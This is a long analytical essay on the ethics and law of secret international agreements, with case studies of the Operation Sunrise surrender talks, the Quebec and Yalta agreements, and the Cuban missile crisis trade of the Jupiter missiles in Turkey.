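Segal also finds cases where private offers leave the contracting parties better off as a group than public ones would. When a dominant firm publicly commits to exclusive contracts with some buyers, a competitor becomes less likely to enter the market, which hurts any buyer who holds out. The firm can use this threat to get each buyer to accept less for signing. If it can also make each contract depend on how all the buyers respond, it can secure the largest total gain while threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. Public commitment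 therefore does not protect a weaker party when the stronger one can use it as a threat.

### Kant's test and Wilson's covenants

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. One of his examples closely resembles A's side deal. A ruler promises another state assistance or territory but reserves the right to break his word when his own state's welfare requires it. Kant argued that if the ruler announced this reservation, other states would avoid him or unite against him.

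The test allows some secrecy. A government can announce that it sometimes holds exploratory talks in private and publishes any resulting agreement without undermining that policy, but it could not do the same with a policy of sometimes trading away part of an ally's guarantee. Kant also admitted that a policy can pass the test and still be unjust, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his intentions. Segal's dominant firm similarly has little need for secrecy.

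The first of President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, announced in January 1918, called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Taken literally, this rules out private bargaining as well as secret agreements. Wilson soon explained that he did not object to confidential discussion of delicate matters, so long as it produced no secret agreement. In 1919 he negotiated much of the peace behind closed doors with the leaders of Britain, France and Italy.

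Wanis-St. John recounts that Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international relations, blamed the new diplomacy for turning negotiation into "a propaganda match". An audience makes concessions harder, which is a good reason to bargain in private but a much weaker reason to hide the agreement afterwards.

### What the law requires

Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant put Wilson's narrower demand into law by requiring members to register their treaties, although lawyers disagreed about whether an unregistered treaty was void. Under the milder Article 102 of the UN Charter, members must still register their treaties with the UN secretariat, which publishes them, but a party to an unregistered treaty loses only the right to invoke it before UN bodies. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice confirmed that failure to register a treaty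 does not make it invalid. The parties can still try to enforce it through tribunals outside the UN or by retaliating for a breach. A and B would therefore risk very little by not registering their side deal.

The law protects outsiders better against agreements that claim to bind them. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state without its consent. If two powers secretly agree to divide a third country, their treaty gives them no legal claim against that country.

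Much of the harm to outsiders, however, comes from what the signatories themselves do or stop doing. If A promises B to keep its troops at home, C has no new duties but less protection. C can complain that A has broken an earlier promise to it only if that promise was specific enough. Where several states share a treaty, Article 41 of the same convention normally requires members that want to modify the treaty among themselves to notify the others. A hidden side deal that modifies the treaty violates this duty.

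The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 protects the US Congress from being kept unaware of international agreements. Senators had found that several administrations had made secret military commitments abroad, as Roosevelt had done in the Quebec Agreement, his wartime deal with Churchill on atomic weapons. The Act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. If publication would harm national security, the text went only to the foreign affairs committees of the two houses, which had to keep it secret.

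Congress amended the Act in December 2022. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report to Congress monthly and publish most agreements within 120 days after they take effect. It must now also report important non-binding instruments, which administrations could previously use to avoid the Act. But the amendment exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which probably account for many of the most sensitive understandings. The Act also gives foreign allies no right to information.

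### Deeks's defence and Bjola's test

In *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, Deeks (2017) studied secret commitments in contemporary practice, mainly those of the United States. She found that most of those that have come to light were consistent with the UN Charter, and that some advanced its purposes. She rejects the idea that governments mostly use secrecy when they intend to break international rules. Deeks also points to secret agreements in 2013 and 2014 in which Qatar promised its Gulf neighbours that it would limit its assistance to hostile groups. A government may accept such a limit more readily if it does not have to admit publicly that it needed one.

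Deeks's defence of secret agreements has limits. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, she acknowledges that such agreements have done much to undermine international stability. She also proposes procedural protections that any state could adopt to reduce the harm that secret commitments do to democracy.

Her evidence comes from commitments that eventually became public, and these may not be typical. They may be worse than the rest if leakers prefer scandals, or milder if governments guard their most embarrassing agreements best. Statistical studies of covert alliances have the same problem, because they can count only the alliances that historians have found.

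Consistency with the Charter is also a low standard from an outsider's point of view, because A's side deal with B could be entirely lawful and still leave C worse off by 3. In July 2017 the United States and Russia secretly agreed to bar Iranian-backed foreign fighters from certain areas of Syria, an agreement Deeks cites to show how common such deals are. Keeping hostile forces apart may well have served peace, but the two powers were deciding who could operate on another country's territory.

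Corneliu Bjola, writing for E-International Relations, doubts that a fixed moral rule can settle when secrecy is acceptable. If good results justify secrecy, nothing restrains negotiators who think they are close to a breakthrough, even though it may not last. But a moral duty to avoid secrecy would rule out secret talks even where they would help enemies deal openly with each other later.

Bjola proposes a four-point test instead:

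- Negotiators should examine how serious and how likely the danger is that they hope to avert.
- They should decide beforehand which lines they will not cross.
- They should check whether a public channel could still work, because agreements reached under public scrutiny have more legitimacy and a better chance of success.
- They should consider whether their method could make matters worse. Secret talks between the United States and the Taliban, for example, would be unlikely to succeed close to the anniversary of the September 11 attacks.

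*The ethics of secret diplomacy* (Bjola, 2013) examines the American programme of extraordinary rendition, in which officials secretly transferred terrorism suspects between countries outside normal legal procedures. Bjola judges secret diplomacy by the quality of the officials' reasoning. He considers it unjustifiable if they invoke no relevant principle, misapply the one they invoke, or fail to think critically about the wider implications.

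Both approaches leave the first judgement to the people who want the talks, who are likely to overrate the danger they are averting. The four-point test includes allies mainly because their reactions could cause trouble. Bjola mentions a more demanding standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, under which negotiators would have to put themselves in the position of everyone affected, but he does not make it part of the test. Adding it would distinguish temporary from permanent secrecy. C might accept not knowing about A's talks with B for some months if A showed it the terms before signing, but it would have no reason to accept a side deal that A meant to hide permanently.

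## What came of secret dealings among the Allies in the Second World War?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hid some arrangements from one another or from smaller allies. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to share information about the atomic bomb project with other countries only by mutual consent. At Yalta in February 1945 they promised Stalin rights in China without telling its leader, Chiang Kai-shek. In March 1945 American and British officers met an SS general in Switzerland and refused to let Soviet officers attend. Governments have since opened most of the documents, so researchers can compare what the leaders knew with what they told their allies.

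### An SS general in Zurich

Early in 1945 an Italian businessman, Baron Luigi Parrilli, brought word to Switzerland that some SS officers in Italy wanted to talk to the Western Allies. The news reached Allen Dulles on 25 February, according to *The Capitulation*, a chapter of the US Army's official history hosted by ibiblio. Dulles ran American intelligence in central Europe from Bern for the Office of Strategic Services (OSS). Parrilli said the officers hoped Britain and America would join Germany in keeping the Russians out of Europe. A chronology released by the CIA shows that on 24 February Allied headquarters at Caserta, near Naples, had told the OSS in Bern that it would not recommend any bargaining over unconditional surrender.

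Karl Wolff, the senior SS officer in Italy, first visited Dulles on the evening of 8 March. The OSS reported the visit to Roosevelt two days later, in a memorandum reprinted in EUCMH's *Capitulation Italy* (2020). Moscow heard of Wolff's approach on 12 March, when the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Molotov did not object, provided Soviet officers could take part.

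Washington and London refused. Wolff was offering to surrender troops who faced British and American armies, and Harriman doubted that Moscow would admit Western officers to a similar surrender in the east. On 16 March Molotov demanded that the contact stop. The British drafted a reply saying they hoped he would not press the point. Bohlen (1945) recorded in *Memorandum by Mr. Charles E. Bohlen, Assistant to the Secretary of State* that Admiral William Leahy wanted this sentence removed because it would suggest to the Soviet government that the decision was up to it. Bohlen and a British diplomat agreed, as they wanted to inform the Soviets without giving them a veto.

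By then two generals, the American Lyman Lemnitzer and the British Terence Airey, had entered Switzerland dressed as tourists, supposedly to buy a dachshund. Papers Past's *Prelude to Peace*, a newspaper report, revealed this the week after the fighting in Italy stopped. Before the generals met Wolff on 19 March, Dulles had sent him a list of questions through Parrilli. Dulles asked what Wolff would do if the German commander, Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, did not return to Italy, and which areas Wolff could control for contact with Allied troops if the army's commanders would not cooperate. These questions, in EUCMH's *Complications, Mar 13, 1945, Memorandum for the President* (2020), go well beyond checking whether an envoy is genuine.

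### What Roosevelt told Stalin

The two leaders argued about the affair for two weeks, in messages reprinted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Operation Sunrise Crossword*. In a message that Stalin received on 25 March, Roosevelt wrote that Allied officers were only investigating a report, and that Soviet representatives would be welcome at Caserta if a surrender conference took place. He added that attempts to arrange a meeting with German officers had not succeeded. As written, that was false, because Dulles, Lemnitzer and Airey had already met Wolff, though Roosevelt may have meant officers with the power to surrender.

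Stalin replied on 29 March that the Germans had used the talks to move three divisions from Italy to the Soviet front. Roosevelt answered that three divisions had left Italy since the new year, only two of them for the east. He said the last had started moving about 25 February, more than two weeks before anybody had heard of a possible surrender. Dulles had actually heard of it on 25 February, but Roosevelt's rebuttal still holds because the Germans had begun all three movements before Wolff met anyone.

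On 3 April Stalin went further, writing that his military colleagues were sure Kesselring, who now commanded in the west, had agreed to let British and American troops advance in return for easier armistice terms. No evidence of such a bargain has emerged. Stalin's main argument was that the exclusion of Soviet officers would otherwise be "inexplicable". Roosevelt denied that any negotiations had taken place in Bern and expressed "bitter resentment" towards Stalin's informers.

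Stalin then wrote on 7 April that he had never doubted Roosevelt's honesty. But he defended his informers, pointing out that General Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, had warned the Russians in February of two coming German attacks, and the main attack had then come somewhere else, near Lake Balaton in Hungary. He still insisted that when one ally met the Germans to discuss surrender, the other should be able to attend if it asked. Roosevelt closed the matter in one of his last messages, calling it a minor misunderstanding. Harriman asked him to remove the word "minor", but Roosevelt refused.

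Stalin was wrong about the bargain, but he had some reason to think that Roosevelt was making the contacts sound more innocent than they were. In their report on the affair, Dulles and von Gaevernitz (1945) wrote that "for weeks the negotiations were like a crossword puzzle". They had also wondered whether the Germans were only trying to divide the Allies. In April, Wolff told Hitler that he was doing just that, though he may have said it to save his life.

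### The surrender at Caserta

On 9 April the Germans asked for an "honorable capitulation" under which their troops would march home with military honours and Germany would keep a modest force to maintain order at home. Field Marshal Harold Alexander, the Allied commander in the Mediterranean, refused to put anything in writing until envoys with full powers reached his headquarters. On 20 April the American and British chiefs of staff ordered him to have Dulles break off contact and to tell the Russians. According to ibiblio, they did so because they believed the Germans did not really mean to surrender on acceptable terms. Three days later, envoys with written authority from the German commander, Heinrich von Vietinghoff, arrived in Switzerland, where they had to wait until the ban on contact was lifted on 27 April.

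At Caserta the Allies handed the envoys the surrender terms on the evening of 28 April. A Soviet general, Aleksey Kislenko, observed the second meeting three hours later. The Germans signed the next day, and the fighting stopped on 2 May, six days before the general surrender in Europe. Under a clause reprinted in TimeGhost's *Surrender of Caserta (4-29-45)*, any general German surrender would supersede the agreement. The Soviets were thus able to observe and had some protection against a separate peace, but they had no say over the terms.

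Kesselring came closer than Stalin to blocking the surrender. He had dismissed Vietinghoff, and on 2 May he ordered Vietinghoff's arrest. He gave way at half past four that morning, after he had argued with Wolff by telephone for two hours and their staffs had argued further. The Italian partisans had no part in the talks either. After the surrender, a German general asked the Americans to restrain them until Allied troops could take over the German supply depots. General Mark Clark agreed because he was anxious to keep the weapons away from communist partisans.

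The secret contacts shortened the war in Italy by days at most. The army's historian concludes that the Germans surrendered only after defeat had left them nowhere to go. In hindsight, the gain looks small compared with the harm done by the quarrel, but Allied leaders in March could not know how soon the German front would collapse.

### Did Bern help to start the Cold War?

Seventeen Moments in Soviet History describes the exchange as foreshadowing the Cold War. Herbert Feis, in *Churchill Roosevelt Stalin*, thought it exposed an older mistrust on Stalin's part, which the wartime alliance had only thinly covered.

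The documents from those months support Feis. In March 1944 the Soviet Union agreed to exchange representatives with Italy and told the Americans only afterwards. Harriman complained about this at the time in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State*, and it is hard to reconcile with Stalin's claim that he would always have invited his allies. In early March 1945 Harriman also pressed Molotov for proper three-power consultation over Rumania, in *The American Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the People's Commissar*. On 7 April Stalin sent Roosevelt two replies, one about Bern and the other about Poland, according to a note to a telegram from the secretary of state, Stettinius. The Polish dispute was over who would govern Poland, so giving Soviet officers a place at the talks in Switzerland would not have settled it.

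Spying made the distrust hard to overcome, because Stalin could read some of his allies' private messages and probably found their reassurances less convincing as a result. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has published a decrypted Soviet cable sent from Washington on 29 March, the day Stalin complained of being shut out. It passed on a British telegram describing how Harriman thought the Western governments should handle the Polish talks.

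Still, the refusal gave Stalin some grounds for his suspicion. Inviting Molotov's officers would have removed Stalin's best argument, and the surrender at Caserta went ahead with Kislenko present. But Soviet officers might have raised objections during the early contacts, when Wolff had little authority and could easily have been scared off. There is little evidence of practical damage. In March Stalin had said that Molotov could not attend the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, to Roosevelt's regret, but he sent Molotov after Roosevelt died.

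### The atomic agreement made at Quebec

British scientists had concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, but the United States then built the industry to make one. By early 1943 the Americans were telling the British very little. Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore the partnership, and they signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. It referred to the project by its British code name, Tube Alloys. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* begins with three promises:

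- Neither country would use the weapon against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties except by mutual consent.

Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would have after the war. A joint committee in Washington would supervise the work. According to an American paper published by the Office of the Historian, scientists in the same field could exchange information freely, but sharing information about large plants required special arrangements that the committee had to approve. Britain gained a right to be consulted about the bomb, but not full access to the knowledge of how to make one.

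Few people knew of the agreement. Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, got a copy on the day of signature "for his most secret information", according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), and Canada got a seat on the committee. Churchill's own colleagues may have known less. In an exchange recorded in Hansard (1954), Herbert Morrison, a former member of the War Cabinet, insisted that the War Cabinet had never heard of the agreement. Churchill replied that he had addressed a telegram to the deputy prime minister and the War Cabinet, but that the words "Tube Alloys" might have slipped out at some point. Roosevelt had signed without asking for the Senate's consent, and the US Congress was not told.

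### Bohr's proposal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the project, thought the secrecy towards Moscow was a mistake. He reasoned that Soviet physicists were good enough to build a bomb within a few years, and that if the Soviet government first learned of the American bomb when it exploded, it would see the bomb as a weapon aimed at the Soviet Union. Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin that the project existed, without technical details, and to propose international control. He thought they had to do this before the bomb was built, because afterwards any offer would sound like a threat.

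Churchill's minister for the project, Sir John Anderson, had suggested something similar in March 1944, and Churchill turned him down. Bohr met Churchill in May but failed to persuade him. Roosevelt received Bohr warmly in August. But on 19 September, at Roosevelt's house at Hyde Park, he and Churchill signed a memorandum that rejected the idea of telling the world about the project. It also called for inquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. The two leaders agreed that "after mature consideration" they might use the bomb against Japan, and that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat.

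The secrecy had already failed to keep out the Soviet Union, the party it mattered most to exclude. Soviet intelligence had known of the British research since 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, was passing information to Soviet agents and had reached the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico a month before the Hyde Park meeting. Harry Truman, a senator in 1943, learned the full story only when he became president in April 1945, by which time Stalin had known of the project for years. At Potsdam that July, Truman casually told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin showed little interest. Stalin received no other official disclosure before Hiroshima.

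Bohr's plan would therefore have revealed almost nothing new to Stalin. Still, it is hard to imagine that Stalin, who had started his own programme in 1943, would have stopped because his allies told him part of what he already knew. He could also have compared their account with his spies' reports, and any omissions might have deepened his suspicion. But Bohr was right that silence gave no security. Roosevelt and Churchill harmed relations with an ally by trying to hide the project, and he knew about it anyway.

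### How Britain lost what it had been promised

The United States respected the clause on use, and British representatives consented on 4 July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. The promises about the post-war years did not survive as well, partly because so few Americans knew about them. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park memorandum, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy. Roosevelt's copy was later found among the papers of his naval aide.

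In November 1945 Truman signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers supporting "full and effective cooperation". When the British asked for a detailed agreement to replace the Quebec terms, American officials objected that Article 102 of the UN Charter would require them to register it, and so make it public. Meanwhile, Congress was writing the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act severely restricted what Americans could share with any foreign country and made no exception for Britain.

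Churchill later said that the Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, had told him there would have been no such Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. McMahon probably overstated the difference it would have made. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist, and Congress did not want to share secrets. In April the administration refused to help Britain build a plant, even though it knew about the agreement. Earlier disclosure would at least have made senators choose openly between the law and a wartime promise.

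When senior members of Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, they were angry that it gave a foreign government a veto over the use of an American weapon. They wanted the veto removed before they voted more aid for Britain. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent and a share of the available uranium in return for limited technical information. Britain had decided a year earlier to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The two governments published the agreement in 1954, eleven years after signing it, and resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Congress changed the law.

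Congress had no chance to object to the deal in 1943, but it later undid it by limiting what American officials could lawfully do. Roosevelt could have told a few congressional leaders about the deal in confidence. In February 1944 his officials told House leaders about the bomb project itself, because they needed help to hide its cost in the budget.

### What the Yalta protocol promised at China's expense

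In early 1945 American commanders expected to invade Japan and wanted the Soviet Union to tie down Japanese troops in Manchuria, in north-east China. *Roosevelt and the Wartime Summit Conferences with Stalin* (Stefan, 1998) argues that Roosevelt had no illusions about Stalin's regime but recognised that it was vital to the war against Germany. He reasoned similarly about Japan. At Yalta, he and Stalin settled the terms for Soviet entry into the war against Japan largely between themselves, and Churchill signed on 11 February against his foreign secretary's advice.

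Stalin agreed to enter the war against Japan two or three months after Germany's defeat. In return, he would receive southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands from Japan, along with several rights in territory that China claimed. At Cairo in 1943, Roosevelt had publicly joined in promising to restore Manchuria to China. The agreement with Stalin formally preserved China's sovereignty there but weakened it in practice. This resembles the side deal in the earlier model, which weakened A's guarantee to C.

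The protocol made the terms on Outer Mongolia, the ports and the railways subject to Chiang's agreement, which Roosevelt would obtain when Stalin advised him to. But it also said that the Soviet claims would be "unquestionably fulfilled" after Japan's defeat, so the three leaders had committed themselves to the outcome before Chiang agreed to it.

They had a better reason for secrecy than usual. Roosevelt told Stalin that anything said to the Chinese was known to the whole world within a day. If Japan had learned of the plan, it could have attacked before Soviet troops crossed Siberia. That risk justified keeping the date of Soviet entry from Chiang, but it was a weaker reason for never asking him, even in general terms, what he could accept over the ports and railways.

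### When Chiang found out, and what he signed

Chiang heard some of the Yalta terms before anyone officially told him. In March Roosevelt described some of Stalin's wishes to the Chinese ambassador in Washington, but did not present them as terms he had already signed. Truman gave the terms to China's premier, T. V. Soong, in June, and the American ambassador formally told Chiang on 15 June, four months after Yalta. Soong went to Moscow at the end of the month to negotiate a treaty.

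Soong had little time and few allies. On 12 July he proposed going home to consult Chiang. Harriman (1945) reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the President* that Stalin said they had better agree before he met Truman at Potsdam, because he wanted to settle the date of Soviet entry into the war with him. Soong left without signing. On 17 July Stalin told the Americans that his wishes were more liberal than the Yalta terms and complained that the Chinese did not understand horse trading. According to the rough notes of that conversation in TimeGhost's *Potsdam Conference (TERMINAL)*, the new secretary of state, James Byrnes, accepted claims that matched the Yalta terms but said that anything beyond them would be difficult.

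The Yalta agreement gave the Americans a limit to hold Stalin to, and without it he might have asked China for more. But the Americans mainly wanted a free port, and they did not support China on every point. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August 1945 and invaded Manchuria the next day. Soviet armies were already on Chinese territory when China signed its treaty with the Soviet Union on 14 August.

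| Subject | Yalta protocol, February 1945 | What China accepted, August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Mongolia | The existing situation to continue | Independence, if a plebiscite confirmed it |
| Port Arthur | Soviet lease of a naval base | Joint naval base for 30 years |
| Dairen | International port, with Soviet interests pre-eminent | Free port under Chinese administration, with half the facilities leased free to the Soviet Union |
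| Manchurian railways | Joint company, with Soviet interests pre-eminent | Joint ownership for 30 years, then return to China without payment |

The largest concession was Outer Mongolia, which had been under Soviet control for two decades but was still legally part of China. Soong had argued that keeping the existing situation meant leaving China's legal claim intact. In exchange for the concessions, Stalin promised to aid only Chiang's government, not the Chinese Communists, and to withdraw from Manchuria within three months of Japan's defeat. Chiang badly wanted both promises. If he had refused to sign, Soviet troops would have been in Manchuria with no commitment to leave.

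The promises helped Chiang less than he had hoped. Soviet forces stripped Manchuria of industrial equipment and let the Communists acquire Japanese weapons. They stayed until May 1946, partly because Chiang asked them to delay leaving until his troops could arrive. The Communists won the civil war in 1949, for many reasons besides these. Stalin made a new treaty with them the next year. By 1955 the Soviet Union had handed back the railways and Port Arthur, decades ahead of schedule, but Outer Mongolia stayed independent.

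The Allies had no obligation to inform Japan, their enemy, of the agreement they made at Yalta, but keeping it secret from Japan also had consequences. In July 1945 the Japanese government was asking Moscow to mediate an end to the war, five months after Stalin had agreed to enter the war against Japan. Hopes of Soviet help gave Japanese leaders a reason to put off a decision on surrender. Japan later denied that the Yalta protocol, which it had never signed, could settle who owned the Kuril Islands, and it still claims the southernmost ones. The dispute has kept Russia and Japan from signing a peace treaty.

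## Why did the secret bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis hold?

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile bases under construction in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. The confrontation ended two weeks later, when the Soviet Union publicly agreed to withdraw its missiles and the United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba. The United States also secretly agreed to remove its own nuclear missiles from Turkey. Neither Cuba nor Turkey took part in the bargain. The promise about the Turkish missiles was only spoken, but the United States kept it, so Moscow fared better than Britain had with the signed Quebec Agreement.

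In a private letter of 26 October, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The annotated *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show that Kennedy's advisers wondered which offer was the real one. Later that day a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, and pressure grew for an air strike.

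That evening President Kennedy answered the first letter and released his reply to the press. In the reply, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962), he asked for the weapons to be made inoperable "under effective United Nations arrangements". His brother Robert, the attorney general, dealt with the Jupiters in person.

### One meeting, two records

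Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that night (*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, 1962). Robert Kennedy wrote his account for the secretary of state three days later (*Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, 1962).

| Subject | Dobrynin's cable | Robert Kennedy's memorandum |
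|---|---|---|
| The Jupiters | No great difficulty, if they were the only obstacle to a settlement | No deal possible, because NATO would have to decide |
| Timetable | Four or five months | Four or five months, in a sentence that somebody crossed out by hand |
| Secrecy | The president could say nothing about Turkey in public | No mention |
| If the bases stayed | The Americans might bomb them, and Moscow would then respond in Europe | The Americans would remove them |
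| Deadline | An answer the next day, as "a request, and not an ultimatum" | A commitment by the next day, as "a statement of fact" |

On 28 October Khrushchev announced over the radio that he was withdrawing the missiles. The same day he wrote a second, secret letter, saying that his public proposals took account of the president's agreement on the Turkish bases (Khrushchev 1962, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). Dobrynin delivered it on 29 October, and Robert Kennedy made him take it back the next day.

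Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy also gave different accounts of that second conversation. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry*, reported that he had asked whether the president really confirmed the understanding on Turkey, and that Kennedy said he did. Kennedy added that such a letter might surface and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He offered his word instead, and noted that the president had kept an earlier spoken promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), however, Kennedy wrote that he had repeated that there could never be a deal, and that Dobrynin had agreed there was none. Even in this version, Kennedy expected a "satisfactory resolution" within four or five months.

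Dobrynin's account is more believable. Khrushchev's letter matches it, but this is weak support because Khrushchev relied on Dobrynin's cable. Better evidence came from Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*. He admitted in 1989, in remarks collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, that the diary behind the book was "very explicit" about the Jupiters being part of the deal, and that he had cut this out. Robert Kennedy's memoranda seem to have been written for the files, since they told Dean Rusk that there was no bargain when Rusk himself had suggested the message to Dobrynin.

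### What Turkey heard

The Jupiter missiles were above ground and easy to destroy, and Washington already thought them obsolete. But NATO's council had approved their deployment, and Turkey saw them as proof that the United States would defend it. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing their removal now would "seriously tear apart NATO". Raymond Hare, the American ambassador in Ankara, had warned that day against letting the Turks think Washington was trading their interests to appease an enemy.

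According to Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, nine American officials knew of the bargain. They did not include Vice President Lyndon Johnson or John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer who ran the removal of the Jupiter missiles. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told McNaughton not to ask why he had been given the job, and McNaughton later said in an interview that the removal had nothing to do with the crisis.

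On 14 December, seven weeks after the meeting with Dobrynin, Turkey first heard that the missiles might be removed. McNamara told the Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, that the Jupiters were obsolete and dangerous, and proposed replacing them with Polaris missiles on American submarines in the Mediterranean. He did not mention Khrushchev. Sancar replied that Turkey would feel alone. American planners then agreed to speak of replacing the Jupiters, never of withdrawing them. They also agreed to keep their deadline of 1 April 1963 out of messages to the Turks and Italians, in case it made anyone suspect a deal.

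The foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, agreed in principle in January, but he told Hare that the army had the final word. The army had good reason to object, because a government that hosted Jupiters had a say in whether they were fired but would have none over missiles on a submarine. The Turks asked to put their own crews on board, and Washington refused. By Erkin's account, Sancar insisted on this out of a general uneasiness that things affecting Turkey were happening to which it was "not privy". Nobody in Washington could tell him that he was right.

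Washington made its offer to Turkey more attractive. It moved up the delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers, on condition that Turkey agreed about the Jupiters. It had planned to cut military aid to $120 million, which an American official thought the Turkish military would see as a "sudden and catastrophic decline", but in March 1963 an American general, Robert Wood, went to Ankara with authority to discuss equipment worth up to $150 million for the following year. The Turkish chiefs of staff stopped stalling. On 14 April the submarine *Sam Houston* called at Izmir, where the press welcomed it, and the dismantling began the next day. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April, according to a note from McNamara described by the National Security Archive (2023). That was almost six months after the meeting with Dobrynin and about a month later than Robert Kennedy had promised.

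The United States also removed its Jupiter missiles from Italy, since it could not easily call them obsolete in Turkey and leave them in Italy. Italian leaders were more willing than Turkish leaders to give the missiles up, and quicker to guess why they were being removed. In January 1963 Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome and found that "almost everyone" he met suspected an agreement with the Russians. The prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and McNamara whether there was one, and both denied it. Most of NATO's other members learned from the newspapers that the Jupiters would be removed.

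### Castro's refusal

Khrushchev announced the withdrawal and accepted international inspection on Cuban soil without consulting Fidel Castro. On 1 November, Castro gave a speech rejecting every form of inspection, even by the Red Cross (Real Time 1960s, *castro rejects international inspections*). Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, reached Havana the next day to explain Soviet policy and repair relations.

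In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Castro and Mikoyan* (1962), Castro complained that many Cubans could not see why Khrushchev had linked Cuba with American bases in Turkey. He compared their position with the years of the Platt Amendment, when the United States controlled Cuba's foreign policy. He thought inspection would again let Washington decide what Cuba could have.

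In *Ciphered Telegram from Anastas Mikoyan to CC CPSU*, Mikoyan (1962) told Moscow he had answered that an American attack had seemed only hours away, and that encoding and translating messages to Havana would have taken too long. Castro reasonably replied that Khrushchev could have told Kennedy he was ready to dismantle the missiles but wanted to discuss it with Cuba first. That would have reduced the tension and given the Cubans a chance to ask for something in return, but it would also have taken time that Khrushchev believed he did not have.

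Castro suspected that Moscow was withholding a letter from him. Mikoyan assured him that he had the whole correspondence, then checked and found that one letter from Kennedy had been left out by mistake. Castro seemed satisfied. His set very probably did not include the letter about Turkey that Robert Kennedy had handed back a few days earlier. Castro later said that he learned of the trade in 1963, when Khrushchev read some correspondence aloud to him during a visit to the Soviet Union.

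Soviet troops controlled the missiles, so Cuba could not keep them, but it could refuse to admit inspectors. Mikoyan suggested that UN officials watch the loading from a ship in a Cuban port without going ashore. The Cubans refused this too, though Castro remarked that ships could be inspected in neutral waters. The two powers did something close to that. The Office of the Historian's *November 1962* lists a report of 8 November on arrangements for American ships to draw alongside the departing Soviet vessels. American planes also continued to photograph the island.

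These methods worked for the large missiles that the Americans knew about, but were much less useful for the short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet forces also had in Cuba, whose warheads American intelligence had not detected. The Soviet Union decided on its own to take these weapons home. In *Cuba Almost Became a Nuclear Power in 1962*, Savranskaya argues that Cuba came close to keeping them, and links the outcome to a difficult meeting between Castro and Mikoyan.

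Castro's refusal to allow UN verification also weakened the one part of the settlement meant to protect Cuba. Kennedy had made his promise not to invade conditional on that verification, which never took place. American and Soviet diplomats discussed a formal declaration in late November but never agreed on one. American officials writing a later memorandum, published by the Office of the Historian, had to piece together the "understandings" from quotations from the 1962 letters.

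### Three explanations

One explanation is that both sides acted quickly and could see each other do it, though this fits the Soviet side better. The Soviet missiles left Cuba within weeks, but Khrushchev had to wait until April for the American Jupiter missiles to leave Turkey, with nothing in writing. Kennedy could have kept the Jupiters, but he wanted them gone anyway, and breaking his word would have ruined a channel he hoped to use again. He also had something to lose from exposure, which Yarhi-Milo thinks makes a secret assurance believable. Khrushchev had less reason to talk while the Jupiters were still in Turkey, because Robert Kennedy was instructed to say that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it.

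Removing the Jupiters quickly also meant that the bargain did not depend on Kennedy's successor. Kennedy was assassinated seven months after the last missile came down. If the missiles had still been standing, Johnson would have inherited a promise he had never heard of, much as Truman did with the Hyde Park memorandum. Because the promise covered only their removal, Johnson had nothing left to carry out.

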